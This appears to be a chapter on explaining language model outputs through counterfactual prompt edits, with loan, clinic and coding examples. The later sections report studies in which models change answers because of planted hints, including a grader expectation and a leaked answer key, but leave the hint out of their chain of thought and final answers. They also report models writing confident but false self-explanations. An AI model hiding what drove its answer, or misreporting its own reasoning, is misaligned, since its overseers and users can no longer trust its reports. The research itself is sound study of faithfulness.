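If participants did equally well with either counterfactual, the bank would gain little from working out which condition applies. The experiment should also include a third group that gets both counterfactuals, because people might do best with both, and a bank could give both without knowing what anyone believes.

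## Explaining the output of a language model

The bank could choose from a short list of changes because Ada's application had only three features. A language model takes a text, called the prompt, and generates another text in reply. Nobody has divided the prompt into features, so the explainer has to decide which parts to vary and which replies count as the same output.

*Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (2026) uses a clinic to illustrate the problem. The clinic fast-tracks patients who score at least 2 under a simple rule, so staff can see which change would have reversed a decision. The clinic later adds a chat assistant, and Dana asks it what would reverse its recommendation to fast-track a patient. It mentions a normal troponin result (a blood test for heart damage) and a less worrying heart trace. When she asks what would happen if only the troponin changed, the assistant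 says it depends on the overall picture. The assistant has given Dana reasons, but no counterfactual she can rely on. To get one, she could change the troponin result in the prompt and run the assistant again.

### Choosing what to vary

An edit to a prompt can replace a word, drop a phrase, change a stated fact or remove an instruction. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues automated the search for informative edits. Their software collects 30 replies to each of tens of thousands of prompts, most of which come from real conversations. A second language model picks out unexpected behaviours and runs 5 to 15 experiments on each, editing the prompt and measuring how often the behaviour still occurs.

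In one case, a model turned a lighthearted comedy into a story of psychological decline. The prompt contained the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted", and the story remained a comedy when the phrase became "I love being accepted". But this edit doesn't show which feature of the phrase mattered. It could be the word "hooked", any suggestion of addiction, or a more general hint of unhappiness. This question didn't arise with the loan model because the application form had already defined the features.

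Looking for the smallest edit doesn't help much either. As *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out, language models can be highly sensitive to spacing, capitalisation and punctuation. The nearest prompt with a different output might therefore differ from the original by one comma. This counterfactual would be true, but few people would feel it answered their question. Karvonen and colleagues filter out unstable behaviour of this kind, such as a story's protagonist changing from Sarah to Anna after a minor rewording. They also filter out edits that change several things at once, since it is then unclear which change made the difference.

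### From a reversal to a shift in probability

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different replies. We can therefore replace the f(x) = y we used for the loan model with P(y given x), the probability that a reply to prompt x shows behaviour y.

A behaviour has to be broader than an exact sequence of words. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a model that summarises news and generates the explanation that a summary should include the key event. A reader can infer that the model's summary of an article about the Paris Olympics opening ceremony will mention the ceremony, but she can't predict the wording.

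Asher and colleagues wrote their conditions for classifiers, but we can restate them for prompts. Let d1 contain the parts of the prompt that the explainee thinks make a difference, and d2 everything else. The incompleteness condition (CI) then requires an edit to d2 alone for which

> P(y* given x1, x2*) − P(y* given x1, x2) ≥ t

The mistake condition (CM) requires an edit to the parts of d1 that she is mistaken about:

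> P(y* given x1*, x2) − P(y* given x1, x2) ≥ t

Here t is the smallest shift that counts as changing the output, and someone has to choose it. Karvonen and colleagues count an edit as changing a behaviour if it moves the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as making no difference if it moves the rate by at most 15. The gap between these thresholds makes sense because 30 replies per prompt give only a rough estimate of the rate. If the true rate were 50% for both prompts, the difference between the two measured rates would have a standard deviation of about 13 points.

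The restated conditions can fail because a language model samples its replies, a problem that did not arise with the loan model. Suppose a user gets a strange reply that the model gives only once in 30 runs. The reply she expected already has a probability of about 97%, so no edit can raise it by 50 percentage points. She may have understood the prompt's effect and got an unusual sample. The explainer should tell her how rare the reply is, which neither condition requires.

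### Two illustrations

The explainees in these illustrations are invented, but Karvonen and colleagues observed the behaviour in real models.

**CI.** Nina gives the model Gemma-3-27B a script containing a function, randomNum, with parameters "max" and "min". The function multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by "max", rounds down, and adds "min". With "max" set to 10 and "min" to 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma's answer is 2 to 9. Nina assumed that Gemma's answer would follow from the arithmetic and that the parameter names made no difference.

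The names therefore belong to d2. Gemma made the error in 26 of 30 replies to the original prompt, but in only 1 of 30 when the parameters were called "a" and "b". If the other replies gave the correct range, the counterfactual about the names satisfies CI. That has to be checked separately, because a reply without this error may contain a different one or not mention the range.

Nina might still conclude that the words "max" and "min" are the problem, or that Gemma needs short names. In further tests, "upper" and "lower" also triggered the error, which counts against the first idea, and "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed it, which counts against the second. The remaining explanation is that Gemma relies too heavily on names that suggest a range. To reach this explanation, Nina needs both the counterfactual and the even-if statement about "upper" and "lower".

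Omar has written a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's message. One rule tells the model to reply with "NO other text". Omar thinks this only removes chatter around the answer, so he expects the model to point out when a file is missing. When one is missing, the model invents a file name instead.

Omar has already considered the rule but is wrong about its effect, so it belongs to d1. Without the rule, the model flags the missing file, and telling Omar this satisfies CM if the shift is large enough. But to learn how to keep replies short without causing the problem, he would have to test another edit, such as adding an exception for missing files.

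Some surprises have causes that are hard to find in a single prompt. One model replaced a user's data with a sine wave when it converted her code to MATLAB, a programming language. According to Karvonen and colleagues, the model has a strong default of plotting sine waves in MATLAB, which also appeared with other MATLAB prompts but never with R or JavaScript. Changing "MATLAB" to "R" might satisfy CI, but the user wanted MATLAB. Knowing about the default would help her more, and she can learn about it only from the model's replies to other prompts.

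### Beliefs about each fact

In *A Definition of Good Explanations and the Challenges Explaining LLM Outputs*, Mahon, Ford and Hackett (2026) propose a definition that also combines counterfactuals with the listener's beliefs. They argue that a good explanation must take into account the listener's prior belief in each fact it could offer. They then use the definition to examine why the outputs of language models are hard to explain well.

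CI and CM use the explainee's beliefs only to decide which features the explanation should change. They assume that she knows what the input was. That is reasonable for Ada, who filled in the form herself, but people who use a company's chatbot often can't see its system prompt. If one of Omar's customers asked about the invented file name, she would learn from the counterfactual about the rule both that the rule exists and that it affected the reply. Only the second concerns how the model works. A definition that includes her belief in each fact can account for both.

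It also requires more of the explainer. A loan application contains three facts about the applicant, whereas a long prompt contains many, and facts about the model's general habits may matter too. An explainer who needs to know how far someone believes each fact has a much larger version of the bank's problem with Ada. The explainer might reduce this problem by first finding the edits that change the output, then asking only about the user's beliefs on the facts those edits change.

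### When the stated reasoning leaves out a hint

Many language models generate a *chain of thought*, a text that works through a problem before the final answer. Reading it looks like the easiest way to learn why the model gave that answer. Researchers test whether it mentions an influence that they already know about, using a design from Anthropic's 2025 paper *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the experiment with 12 models whose weights are publicly available:

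1. The model answers a multiple-choice question without a hint.
2. It answers the same question with a hint that points to a randomly chosen wrong answer.
3. If its answer changes to the one in the hint, the experiment counts the hint as having influenced it.
4. A classifier then checks whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

The researcher thus starts with an edit that reverses the model's answer and checks whether the model's own explanation mentions it. Young reports that in Anthropic's experiment, two models from early 2025 acknowledged hints that influenced their answers 25% of the time (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 39% of the time (DeepSeek-R1). In his own experiment, the overall rate was 69.7%, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The number of parameters a model used explained little of the variation.

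The table gives his results for the five hints that added text to the question. He classified the chains of thought in two ways. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether, according to the chain of thought, the answer depended on the hint. In the other, he accepted any chain of thought that contained certain keywords and sent the rest to a panel of three language models.

| What the hint claimed | Answers it changed | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, according to keywords and panel |
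|---|---|---|---|
| The model had chosen this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question give this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without authorisation | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two methods disagree most about the professor, probably because many chains of thought mention the professor without presenting the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer. If the chain of thought doesn't mention the hint, a reader may not think about it. But if it mentions the hint and then appears to reach the answer on other grounds, she has a reason to believe that the hint made no difference.

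Results also vary between experiments on the same model. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 39% in Anthropic's experiment and 74.8% in Young's. Young suggests that the difference is due to his more explicit hints, his broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. Chua and Evans (2025) found in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* that R1 described a cue's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model not trained in extended reasoning. This comparison within a single test is more informative than any of the three figures for R1.

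Some answers may also have changed by chance, since Young ran each question only once without a hint. Putting the target option first, without adding any text, moved the answer to the target in 186 of 5,976 runs, or about 3%. If chance alone did so in 2% of runs, it would account for about 120 cases for each hint. That would be almost a fifth of the cases in the first row of the table, but it would make little difference to the last row. In those cases, a chain of thought that doesn't mention the hint isn't misleading, because the hint had no effect. Young set the models to vary as little as possible, which should reduce the number of such cases, but repeated runs without the hint would have measured it.

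Suppose a model answers C without a hint and B when the prompt mentions the professor's opinion, and its chain of thought gives only scientific reasons for B. A reader who knows only those reasons understands the output incompletely, because they leave out the feature that changed the answer. CI would require the counterfactual "Without the professor's opinion, the model would have answered C." If she also takes the scientific reasons to be sufficient, she will falsely believe that the model would answer B without the hint.

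Many users see only the final answer, where acknowledgements are rarer. Using a keyword search, Young found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. He suggests that the models systematically suppress the acknowledgement. A simpler possibility is that final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning, whatever it contains. One could test this by checking how often final answers also omit other important steps.

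### Predicting answers to altered questions

Hint experiments check for one influence that the researcher planted. Hase and Bansal used a more general test, counterfactual simulation, in which people predict the output for an altered input. In 2023, *Do Models Explain Themselves?* applied this test to language models' explanations of their own answers, calling it *counterfactual simulatability*. In its example, a model's answer is that eagles can fly, and its explanation is that all birds can fly. A reader would infer that the model will give the same answer for penguins. If it answers that penguins can't fly, both answers are correct, but the explanation has given the reader a false belief about the model. As Ben's case showed, CI and CM don't rule out such mistakes.

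The study found that readers often drew wrong inferences from such explanations, and that their inferences were no more reliable when the explanations were plausible. The models it tested are long out of date, but the definition is still in use. *Self-CTRL* (2026) adopts it and points out that an explanation can be good even if the behaviour isn't. For example, "I refuse prompts if and only if they contain the word 'bomb'" describes a poor policy, but if it is true, a reader can use it to predict exactly when the model will refuse too much or too little.

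*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compares predictions of a model's answers made with and without its explanations. People and language models acting as judges saw a yes-or-no question, a model's answer and a follow-up question, and predicted the model's answer to the follow-up. They then did the same task with the model's explanation also shown. Some follow-ups changed the wording ("Could a cheetah outrun a sports car?" instead of "a car"), while others changed "all" to "some" or added facts.

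Explanations made both people and judges more accurate. The weaker judge gained about 30 percentage points on average and the stronger one about 15. The stronger judge had less room to improve because it already predicted more answers correctly. The gains were similar whether the model wrote its explanation before or after answering.

Two things besides a better understanding of the model could explain the gains. The judges could decide that the answer didn't follow from what they had seen, so part of the improvement may come from greater willingness to answer. Without explanations, the weaker judge was right only 40.5% of the time on one kind of follow-up, which is worse than guessing between yes and no. An explanation may also supply facts about cheetahs or birds that help a judge find the *correct* answer, which a model that is usually right will usually give. Testing the judges on questions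 that the model gets wrong would separate these effects better.

Karvonen and colleagues built a harder test from their investigations. A language model reads a conversation and a proposed edit, then estimates the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. The edits that made no difference are plausible too, because the investigator thought they were worth testing. In Nina's case, the language model would estimate the probability that renaming the parameters changes Gemma's answer.

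They used the test to evaluate three tools that translate a model's internal activity into words or labelled concepts, and none improved the predictions. The tools' output almost always described both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. One tool's output explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. A reader who learns that "range" and "max" were active inside Gemma still has to guess whether the name caused the error. The result covers only tools that read a model's internal activity. The same kinds of tools have helped to find behaviours that researchers deliberately trained into a model.

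A model may not be the best source of explanations for its own output. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict whether an edit would change their own behaviour. The models improved substantially, including on hint experiments they had not trained on, but a different model trained on the same data predicted the behaviour equally well. The training therefore gave no evidence that a model has private access to the causes of its own replies.

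Models trained to write explanations in their own words produced ones that helped weaker models predict the behaviour but misled stronger models, because they contained confident, specific counterfactuals that were often false. Such an explanation may still be better than nothing for a reader who had no view, but it replaces a true belief with a false one for a reader who would have predicted correctly.

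Larger models seem to be better at producing counterfactuals about themselves. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models for edits that would change their own decisions, and larger models' edits did so more often. One way of prompting produced smaller edits that matched human reasoning more closely but changed the decision less often, so a user who judged the edits by how sensible they looked would have preferred the less reliable ones.

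Even a simple list of reasons needs interpretation. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) distinguishes two conclusions a reader may draw when a model cites a feature. One is that changing the feature would change the output. The other is that keeping the feature would preserve the output even without the other information. If Dana's assistant cites troponin, she may expect a normal result to reverse the recommendation, although the heart trace alone would sustain it. She can test the first conclusion by changing the troponin result, and the second by keeping it and removing the other details that can vary.

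Dana can run the model herself, which gives her an advantage over Ada. Karvonen and colleagues put the cost of a full investigation at one to two dollars, or less than a tenth of that with a cheaper investigator. Omar's customer can't do the same with the system prompt, which she can't see or edit, so she still depends on what Omar tells her.
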